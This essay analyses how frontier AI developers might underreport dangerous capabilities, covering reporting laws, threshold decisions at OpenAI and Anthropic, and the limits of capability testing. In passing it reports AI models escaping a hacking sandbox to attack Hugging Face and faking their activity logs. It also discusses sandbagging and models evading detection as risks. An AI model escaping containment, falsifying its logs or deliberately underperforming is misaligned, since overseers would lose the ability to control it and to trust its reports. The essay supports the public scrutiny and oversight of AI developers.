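# Detecting unreported capability milestones at frontier AI developers

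## What it means to underreport a capability milestone

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies test their own models for abilities that could do great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human direction. A capability milestone is an ability of this kind that a developer should report when it first appears, because the developer has promised to or because the law requires it. A developer underreports a milestone when it fails to report that a model has reached it, reports it late, or understates the ability, whether intentionally or not.

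The developer holds nearly all the evidence. It can test a model during training and use it internally, while outsiders usually have to wait for its release or an invitation. That delay can last weeks or months, or indefinitely if the company never releases the model. An incident in July 2026 shows how much outsiders then depend on the company's own account. Hugging Face, a repository of open-source AI tools, announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. Days later, OpenAI said that the attacker had been its own models, which had escaped from a hacking test, and that one of them was "an even more capable pre-release model". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* raised the question of how often models in development had done such things at companies that decided not to disclose it, which nobody in Sacramento or Washington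 could answer.

### The proposal to report at first sight

The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that the public should learn when a lab "first observes" a novel and major capability, "as measured by the lab's own safety plan". Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance and alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote it just after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill on which they disagreed. They agreed that the public cannot deliberate about technology it doesn't know about, and they thought a company could conceivably build world-changing systems more or less in secret.

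The lab would disclose only that it had the capability, not how it achieved it. The federal government's AI Safety Institute could report this without naming the lab. Governments could require the disclosure, or companies could adopt it voluntarily. Ball and Kokotajlo also propose publishing the goals and principles that a company trains its models to follow, publishing the company's arguments that its models will not cause a catastrophe, and protecting whistleblowers.

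A duty to announce major capabilities that begins at first observation is strong on timing, because it covers models that are still in training or used only by the company's staff. Its weakness is that the lab controls all the measurement. The lab decides which capabilities count as major when it writes the safety plan, how hard to look when it runs the tests, and whether it has "observed" a capability when it interprets the results. A lab with a vague plan and cursory tests could comply in full without ever announcing anything, while a lab with a strict plan and thorough tests would announce often and get bad press for it.

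Anonymity would reduce that last problem. Noam Kolt and colleagues recommend anonymised reporting for much the same reason, according to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's summary of their paper. But anonymity makes an announcement harder to check, because outsiders can't match it to a particular model.

There is still a case for the wording, because developers know their models best and a legislature that drew up its own list of dangerous capabilities would have to keep rewriting it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's later law, defends a similar arrangement. It argues that the state should trust companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, since they hold much of the technical expertise, and that public bodies should then check their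 claims. On that view, the developer's own plan is a reasonable place to start, as long as someone checks the developer's claims.

### Thresholds, frameworks, system cards and internal deployment

A capability threshold is a developer's written criterion for when a model has reached a capability. For example, a developer might write, "A model crosses this line if it gives a person with basic training in biology enough help to make a dangerous pathogen."

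The safety framework is the published policy in which the developer sets its capability thresholds and commits to a response if a model crosses one. For example, the developer might promise to withhold any model that crosses the biology threshold until the developer has a working filter for dangerous questions. The system card, or model card, is the report published with a model. In this example, it would give the model's score on a biology test and the developer's conclusion that the model is below the threshold.

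Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that developed it. The developer's engineers might use a model to write software for four months before its public release. The developer might also never release the model, and would then not need to publish a system card.

### Six ways for a crossing to go unreported

If the model can do what the biology threshold describes, the most familiar failure is concealment, where the developer knows this but leaves the result out of the system card or reports a lower one. Concealment is always intentional, and the evidence of it is mostly inside the company, in test logs, messages, drafts and the memories of the people who ran the tests. Outsiders can later try to disprove a false statement in a system card, but they have no statement to check if the developer says nothing about an unreleased model.

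A developer may also never test for the capability. This can be unintentional, as when a team short of time tests for the dangers that worry it most or nobody thinks of this one, but a company that expects a bad result may also choose not to test. The omission is visible if the developer's framework sets a threshold for the capability and the system card reports no result for it. If the framework never mentioned the capability, comparing the two documents won't reveal the omission.

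Weak testing is harder to spot, because a result does exist. If testers give the model poor instructions, no tools and only one try at each question, it can score below the milestone's threshold. Getting a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation. Poor elicitation can be an honest mistake or sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, either by the model itself or arranged by its developer. The score alone doesn't show which happened. The testing method can reveal weak testing if the developer publishes it, as can a later test in which someone else gets a much higher score from the same model.

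In other cases the test is sound and the score is high, but the developer still reports no crossing because of how it interprets the threshold. For example, the model might help volunteers with nine out of ten steps, and the developer might decide that this is not "enough help to make" a pathogen. This decision is conscious but not necessarily dishonest, since fair-minded people will disagree about what counts as "enough". If the developer publishes both the scores and its reasoning, there is good public evidence of the decision, because anyone can compare the results with the threshold and disagree.

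A company can also report a capability late without intending to. If it finds the capability in February and reports it in August, it may have delayed the report on purpose, or its approvals may have been slow. The evidence of lateness is the dates when the test ran, when staff began to use the model, and when the report came out. Outsiders can always see the report's date, but they need the company's records or honest answers to learn the other two.

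The developer can also raise, redefine or delete the threshold so that the model no longer crosses one. This is always deliberate, but the motive may be good, as when better science shows that the old threshold was badly chosen. The public evidence is clearest in this case, because anyone can compare the old and new texts as long as somebody kept the old one. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain red lines. Those promises concern what a company does about a threshold, so weakening them leaves the threshold unchanged and is not underreporting, though it does show how freely developers revise what they have published.

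Concealment is the only one of these failures that requires bad faith, so a rule against lying would cover a small part of the problem. According to IAPS's summary, Kolt and colleagues therefore discuss legal sanctions for negligent as well as deliberate misreporting.

### What developers must report, to whom and when

Three texts contain the main duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces the statute. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary. Companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but companies may show this in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*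 (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The RAISE Act duties described below come from the amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | California: SB 53 | EU: Code of Practice | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public; material changes within 30 days, with a justification | To the EU's AI Office within five business days of internal approval; public summary where necessary | As in California |
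| Report on a model | Public, before or at deployment | To the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market; public summary where necessary | As in California |
| Risk from internal use | Confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | No separate periodic report | Confidential summary to an office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, or on a schedule that the office accepts |
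| Incidents | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery | To the AI Office within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | To the same New York office within 72 hours |
| First observation of a capability | No report | No report | No report |

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. These developers must describe in a framework how they define and assess their capability thresholds. The state sets no thresholds of its own, so SB 53 leaves the measuring to developers, as Ball and Kokotajlo do.

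The transparency report, which can be part of a system card, must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far third parties took part. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the unredacted text for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements unless it made them reasonably and in good faith, an exception that would presumably cover many weak tests and narrow readings.

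SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Access given to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. A model that only the company's own staff use therefore never triggers a transparency report. The periodic summaries of risk from internal use provide some of the missing information, but the public does not see them. According to a September 2025 analysis by a California State Assembly committee, late amendments removed risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosures. The statute also exempts the summaries from California's public records law.

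A new capability does not by itself trigger an incident report under SB 53. In the findings that open the law, the legislature wrote that timely reports would help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that threaten the public, but the law defines a critical safety incident much more narrowly. The definition covers tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and loss of control that kills or injures someone. The only kind that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

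The Hugging Face attack tested this definition within months. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local (2026). KQED had earlier attributed this partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations. But the statute's exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing for hacking.

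Mission Local also reports that, according to the research nonprofit METR, the agents faked parts of their activity logs. One could argue that this was deception aimed at monitoring, though it would still be unclear whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over the attack on other grounds, public nuisance and unfair competition.

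California does not appear to have amended these duties since. Its 2026 session produced two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a framework for independent audits and a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things California had yet to ensure.

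The EU Code requires more evidence and comes closer to an early warning. A signatory must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and give its reasons. The AI Office therefore receives a forecast of the next crossing, but the developer does not have to notify it on the day the crossing happens.

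In the Model Report, the Code's counterpart to a system card, a signatory must explain how it elicited the model's abilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These give a regulator some chance of recognising a weak test. The signatory must update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" when the model's capabilities change materially, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days of its being "confirmed". An update is confirmed once the company has completed its own approvals, so a slow committee can delay the start of the five days.

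The AI Office may learn something about an unreleased model in other ways. A signatory may have to reassess its framework when a model's capabilities change materially, and it must send any revised framework to the Office. The AI Act itself requires a developer to notify the Commission when a model enters the "systemic risk" class, but the usual test for that class is the computing power used in training, a much cruder measure than a capability threshold. The Code's incident rules are also broader than California's, because they require a developer to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days even if no one was killed or hurt.

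New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did, which leaves them less room to delay reaching that conclusion.

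None of the three therefore requires a report when a developer first observes a capability. Suppose a model crosses the biology threshold in a company test on 1 February, staff start using it the same week, and the company releases it on 1 August. Under Ball and Kokotajlo's rule, the public would hear in February. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services might receive a confidential summary by about the end of April, if the developer had assessed the risk from internal use and kept to the three-month schedule, and the public would read about the model in August. The AI Office would also have the Model Report by August, or up to 15 business days later if it accepted an interim version. If the company never released the model, no public report would be due.

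In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require monitoring of models under training or evaluation for serious incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company defines these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. Even with this change, a developer would still not have to report a model that was capable of such conduct but had so far shown it only in a well-sealed test.

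## How a developer decides whether a threshold has been crossed

Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice sets capability thresholds, so each developer designs and runs its own procedure for deciding whether a model has crossed one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes one such procedure and was written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI also keeps an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, to guide its own decisions about the most serious risks.

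A developer's self-assessment has roughly six steps. The developer writes the threshold, chooses the tests, chooses which version of the model to test and when, sets the score that will cause concern, weighs the results, and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. A choice at any step could change the result from a crossing to a non-crossing, and an honest choice can do this as easily as a dishonest one.

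### Writing the threshold

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into three risk tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches Tier 2 if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field, and counterfactual assistance is help beyond what that person could get without the model. A model reaches Tier 3 if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can use connected equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

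OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. This baseline is strict, because help from a new model counts even if older chatbots already give it. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the tools on the market at the time, the baseline would rise with every release, and a model could stay below Tier 2 merely because its predecessors were nearly as dangerous. But OpenAI doesn't quantify "meaningful" help, so two careful assessors could disagree about whether a given amount qualifies.

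Some thresholds are missing or provisional. OpenAI names harmful manipulation as a risk but sets no tiers for it, because it says monitoring after release may address the problem better than testing beforehand. A model therefore can't cross a manipulation threshold at OpenAI. The tiers for loss of control are mostly "exploratory", and OpenAI warns that they may change substantially. One of them covers models that can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, which would be hard to establish by evaluation because such a model could hide the ability being tested.

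### Choosing the tests, the model and the score

Developers can't directly test whether a model would help someone release a pathogen, so they use proxy evaluations, which are tests that stand in for the dangerous ability. It isn't obvious how well these work. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined whether the usual tests capture a model's potential to help amateurs make bioweapons.

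One of Anthropic's tests shows how indirect a proxy can be. The system card for its model Claude Mythos 5 describes a task that Anthropic built with Dyno Therapeutics. The model receives RNA sequences with a measured score for each, predicts the scores of other sequences, and designs new ones that should score highly. Anthropic calls this a "necessary but insufficient" indicator of the ability to design new biological sequences, which is only one part of making a weapon. A developer that tested mainly the parts of the job that its models do badly would find fewer threshold crossings, even though each test could look sensible on its own.

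The choice of model version matters because a model changes throughout its training. A version that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may score low because it refuses. Anthropic therefore used an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, without those safeguards, when experts tried to misuse the model and when teams planned attacks with it. Anthropic used the finished model where refusals were unlikely to lower the result, including in an exercise on defending a crop against disease. It didn't directly compare the two versions, though it expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. If later training had added substantially to those abilities, the trials on the earlier version would have missed the increase.

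The developer has similar freedom over when to assess a model. OpenAI promises to test models before deployment, but says only that it "may" assess them during development. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model evades human oversight. A model that OpenAI kept for its own staff could therefore reach the top biology tier without coming under this framework, although the Preparedness Framework might still cover it. OpenAI will consider every six months whether to update its report to regulators on its most capable released models, but it considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

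Developers can also change how often they test. According to the change log for Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy or RSP (Anthropic, 2026), in 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This probably improved the tests, but it also allowed a new ability to go unnoticed for twice as long.

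Next comes the score. OpenAI sets in advance the level of performance that indicates a possible crossing. Anthropic did the same for several tests of Mythos 5, and the results show how much depends on where the line is:

| Test of Mythos 5 | Level that Anthropic set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a virus (two tasks) | Above 0.80 | 0.77 and 0.91 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.56 |
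| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | All 10 pathogens on at least one screening method, for "low concern" | 2 of 10 |
| Designing RNA sequences | Above the 75th percentile of human participants | Above it |

Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on the planning task, below the 0.81 and 0.82 of earlier models. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped steps the marking scheme rewards, and it didn't claim that the model had become safer. A less careful developer could have reported that the model fell short of the pass mark. On the DNA test, Anthropic reported no concern, but a developer that considered two pathogens enough to raise concern would have reported one.

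Even a fixed score may not settle whether a threshold has been crossed. In an online argument under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic argued that, under the original policy, a score of 50% on tests of autonomous replication was enough to cross the threshold. Anthropic had read the policy as leaving room for judgement. If the critic was right, the company had added a judgement step that the original policy did not include.

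### Weighing the results and deciding

According to OpenAI, some evaluations can help rule out the possibility that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. After a high score, the company looks at further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, consultations with specialists, and expensive tests by third parties. It then makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence.

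Developers have good reason to be cautious about high scores, because proxy tests are usually easier than the tasks they stand in for. A model that answers exam questions about viruses can't necessarily guide an amateur through months of laboratory work. But the process favors finding that no threshold has been crossed, since a low score can end the inquiry, while a high score leads the developer to gather more evidence, which can also result in that finding.

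Ruling out a crossing is also harder than it looks. OpenAI says it treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Suppose a model scores 40 on a test and the level for concern is 60. The model's best score could still be 60 or higher. To rule out a crossing, testers need evidence that they came close to the model's best, or a wide enough safety margin. OpenAI says it uses "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't say how wide they are.

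Developers could correct most of this bias against finding a crossing by treating a threshold as crossed whenever they cannot rule it out. OpenAI gives an example of having done this "out of an abundance of caution", but doesn't promise to do so again. Because the difficult cases are the uncertain ones, I expect a firm promise to follow this rule would matter more than further improvements to the tier definitions.

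The developer makes the final decision itself. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and "may" seek the views of outside experts. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides. Anthropic says it may go into less detail about whether a model has crossed a threshold if it already has the protections that threshold calls for. This is a reasonable use of a safety team's time, but it leaves a poor record of when a capability first appeared.

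### How OpenAI handled Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI publicly applied the "cannot rule out" rule to Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, tests over the previous few days and expert assessments had led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than "High".

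A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise a new kind of attack on well-defended targets and carry it out from beginning to end when given only a general goal. Tier 3 in the *Frontier Governance Framework* has almost the same wording, although OpenAI did not mention that tier in its statement.

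This was close to Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo's proposal that developers report a capability when they first observe it. The public heard about the capability within days of the tests, while the model was still in development, even though SB 53 did not require OpenAI to announce it. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. By 1 September, the company believed that it did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the reasons. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far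 better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In work led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

The positive finding required judgement too. The Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, but the expert-led examples that OpenAI published involve one browser and one operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the finding could have argued that two systems do not count as "many". OpenAI interpreted its threshold cautiously and said so before release.

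I would be careful about generalising from the 7 August statement, which came within weeks of OpenAI's admission that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Silence about another powerful hacking model would have been risky for the company at that point. The statement is good evidence that a developer can apply the rule quickly, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would do so without public attention. It also contained no test scores and covered only Astra's cybersecurity risk.

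To check the developer's judgement, an outsider would need the results and dates of both successful and failed attempts, a list of the targets and how well defended they were, and a record of any human help. The best check would be to repeat some of the tests on a version of Astra without its cyber safeguards.

### Novel weapons at Anthropic

Anthropic faced a harder case with Mythos 5 in June 2026. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. It crosses CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the rare expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. With such a model, a well-resourced team could go from designing an agent to dispersing it without having to recruit one of a few world-leading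 specialists.

Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos 5 had crossed the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds, and it made opposite decisions about the two. For CB-1, it found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes, so it treated Mythos 5 as having the capability and applied the associated protections. For CB-2, it called the judgement "much less clear and obvious" than for previous models and placed Mythos 5 near the threshold, but concluded that the model had not crossed it.

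The strongest evidence that the threshold had been crossed came from a plant biology exercise. Six PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools.

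Other trials suggested that the model had not crossed the threshold. Five teams of three used it to plan a biological catastrophe, and all of their plans had critical gaps. Expert testers found that the model tended to propose complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work, and that it occasionally made errors that would have ruined a project if nobody had caught them. It was also poor at generating ideas and recovering from mistakes. Anthropic expected that better prompting and tools could probably fix some of the faults, including invented citations and data, so not all of these weaknesses are reliable grounds for ruling out a crossing.

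The dispute is mostly about whether the model helps experts or replaces them. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel bioweapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It also thinks the model may now be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It decided this fell short of the CB-2 threshold because the model does not replace most forms of world-class expertise. A stricter reader could object that a team only needs the model to replace the specialist it lacks.

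Anthropic had changed the wording of CB-2 shortly before, on 26 May 2026, in version 3.3 of the RSP. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published terms, quotes Anthropic's explanation. The company regards the change as a clarification of what it had always meant, and believes that its earlier arguments for why models did not cross the old threshold would also work for the new one.

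That may well be right about earlier and weaker models. For Mythos 5 the change looks important, because a model that materially increases an expert team's chances would seem, on a plain reading, to help the team significantly. The new text can be defended because it describes a more specific ability and is easier to argue about. But a developer that makes a threshold more demanding just before its most capable model approaches it should expect people to ask whether it wrote the new wording before or after it had the test results.

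An outsider would therefore need the drafts of the revised threshold, the dates of the Mythos 5 trials, the teams' plans, the marking schemes, each grader's scores, and Anthropic's reasons for giving weak ideas more weight than the crop disease exercise. Six teams are too few to support firm conclusions, so a repeat with more teams would help. Much of this material would be dangerous to publish, so realistically it would be read by a reviewer with security clearance or a confidentiality agreement.

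Anthropic responded to the risk by adding new filters on frontier biology research when it released the model for general use as Claude Fable 5, and by offering the full biological capabilities only to vetted users. Whether the threshold was "crossed" or "nearly crossed" therefore made less difference in practice than in what the company reported. Anthropic also found, "with some uncertainty", that a later model, Mythos 5.1, had not crossed CB-2.

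### A twofold speed-up of research

Anthropic's other difficult threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI development. The older RSP had two levels. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate progress.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but admitted that ruling it out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the RSP dropped that threshold. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new one applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Version 3.0 also added a separate threshold for sabotage, which Anthropic considers similar in spirit to AI R&D-4 and which it believes several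 of its past models would meet.

In April Anthropic clarified that "progress" means the growth of AI capabilities overall, so a model that doubled researchers' productivity would not necessarily cross the threshold. Researchers can write code twice as fast and still wait just as long for a training run to finish. Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the substance of the policy. However, it ruled out an interpretation under which a model would have crossed the threshold sooner.

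Anthropic gave two main reasons for finding that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold. Its staff had used the model extensively before release and did not find it close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. The company also saw no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. To assess this, it used a capability index that combines many test results into one score. Mythos 5 scored above the historical trend, but by about as much as its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Anthropic reasoned that a self-reinforcing speed-up would have widened the gap.

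This threshold requires a "sustained" doubling of pace, which has to last for some time before it shows in a trend. By then the company may have been using the model for months. AI's contribution is also hard to separate from the effect of more chips, more staff or a good idea. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's clearest evaluations of research ability no longer register improvements because models have reached the top of the scale. The company therefore has to rely mostly on the trend and the opinions of staff.

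Anthropic also keeps an index of how much of its research Claude leads, which is easy to confuse with the threshold. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would take three-quarters as long, a speed-up of a third. Under the same assumptions, Claude would have to lead half of the work to double the pace. But Claude also helps with the work that people lead, so the pace could in principle double while Claude led only a small share. A rising share is a reason to look harder at the pace of research, but it isn't enough to determine whether the threshold has been crossed.

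To check Anthropic's conclusion, an outsider would need the scores behind the trend for released and unreleased models, computing power and staff figures for the same period, and project records showing who did what and how long it took. They would also want to know how the company decides which work Claude "leads". The research nonprofit METR tested Mythos 5 and reached conclusions consistent with Anthropic's, although METR (2026) had found that the company's February report did not adequately support its case about automated research. Anthropic has since judged that Claude Opus 5 does not cross the threshold either.

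### Pressure to find no crossing

The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold know the consequences for their company. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP and led its rewriting, describes the effect of the older policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed AI R&D-5, or the threshold for helping state weapons programmes, the policy would have required it to pause or slow down unilaterally. Karnofsky thought this could be extremely damaging to the company and would bring little visible public benefit. He writes that there was "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant ...", though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

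I find Karnofsky's admission of pressure more convincing than his opinion of the decisions. He was well placed to feel the pressure, and admitting it had no obvious benefit for Anthropic except as an argument for the new policy. But he also advised on how the company applied the policy, and this kind of pressure works mainly by making the convenient answer seem reasonable. His opinion is honest evidence of how the decisions looked from inside, but someone without a stake would have to review the records to confirm it.

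The pressure matters most in what Karnofsky calls the "grey zone", where a company can't make a good case that the risk is low or a compelling case that it is high. Anthropic activated stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its model would give novices little help with weapons. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. When the evidence is this unclear, the result depends on the company's rule for handling uncertainty, and the people applying that rule have a reason to prefer one answer.

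Karnofsky's remedy was to reduce the consequences for a developer of crossing a threshold. Version 3.0 of the RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months on the overall danger from its models, including internal models that it thinks add significant risk. Karnofsky expects reports to be more honest if they only have to describe the risk than if they have to prove the company has met a standard.

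Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive. They agree that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, and they value the reports. But they point out that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. Critics who commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* were harsher, and one argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

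The Mythos 5 assessment was an early test of the remedy, with mixed results. Anthropic wrote frankly, as Karnofsky had hoped, about how close the model came to CB-2. It also concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. The company had just rewritten that threshold, and a crossing would no longer have obliged it to pause. Lower stakes may have made Anthropic more candid about the evidence but no more willing to declare a crossing.

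### Two rulebooks

The RSP is voluntary, and Anthropic now has a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for its legal duties. Anthropic says the framework covers, among other subjects, cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage and loss of control. The February rewrite of the RSP removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, so anyone who reads only the RSP, which is better known, will miss those subjects. Anthropic says it wants to keep the RSP focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and handle further legal requirements separately.

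Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legally required framework is sensible, since a company should be free to promise more than the law requires. But whether a model has crossed a threshold can then depend on which document is applied. OpenAI warns that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic defines CB-1 and CB-2 the same way in both of its documents, so the judgement about Mythos 5 applied under both. If Anthropic changed CB-2 only in the voluntary policy, the definitions would no longer match.

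### Who should write the thresholds

The problem extends beyond these two companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from omitting things that at least one competitor already does.

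The companies were weakest in the areas that matter for deciding whether a threshold has been crossed. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps or would act "as appropriate", and it was unclear who would make the final decision. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

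These percentages have limitations. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and based their criteria on a scheme some of them had helped design. They scored what companies promised in writing, which may be better or worse than what the companies do, and their scores predate the RSP rewrite and OpenAI's new framework. The comparison between companies is more informative than the totals, because a score of 34% partly reflects how demanding the criteria are.

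Ball's case for letting developers write the thresholds holds up against much of this, and Karnofsky's experience supports it. He helped design the original policies in 2023 and now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to persuade governments to act. That mistake would have been much harder to correct if a legislature had put the line into law. OpenAI's handling of Astra also shows that a company can write a demanding threshold and then announce that its own model may have met it.

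One objection to this much control is that a developer can also revise a threshold's wording when a model gets close to it. Anthropic revised CB-2 and judged Mythos 5 against it within a few weeks. Anthropic is one of the more open companies, and it publishes a change log and marked-up versions of its policy. If a company published neither, outsiders might not notice that it had changed a threshold.

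I think the second case is stronger when a threshold changes between the start of testing and the decision, and that Ball's is stronger otherwise. A modest rule would solve much of the problem. Developers could keep writing and revising their thresholds, but if a threshold changed while a model was being tested, they would have to report the model's result under both the old wording and the new.

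## Why a test can miss a capability that a model has

A developer can set a clear threshold, keep its wording unchanged and still miss that a model has crossed it, because its testers may not have elicited the model's full ability. A test score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, since success shows that the model has the ability but failure may be due to how the testers ran the test.

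Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that more testing can't turn this lower bound on a model's capability into an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell when testers have found the best a model can do. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model that at first exploited only 5% of the flaws in one hacking test. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its steps, and it exploited 71% of the flaws with one attempt at each and all of them with several attempts.

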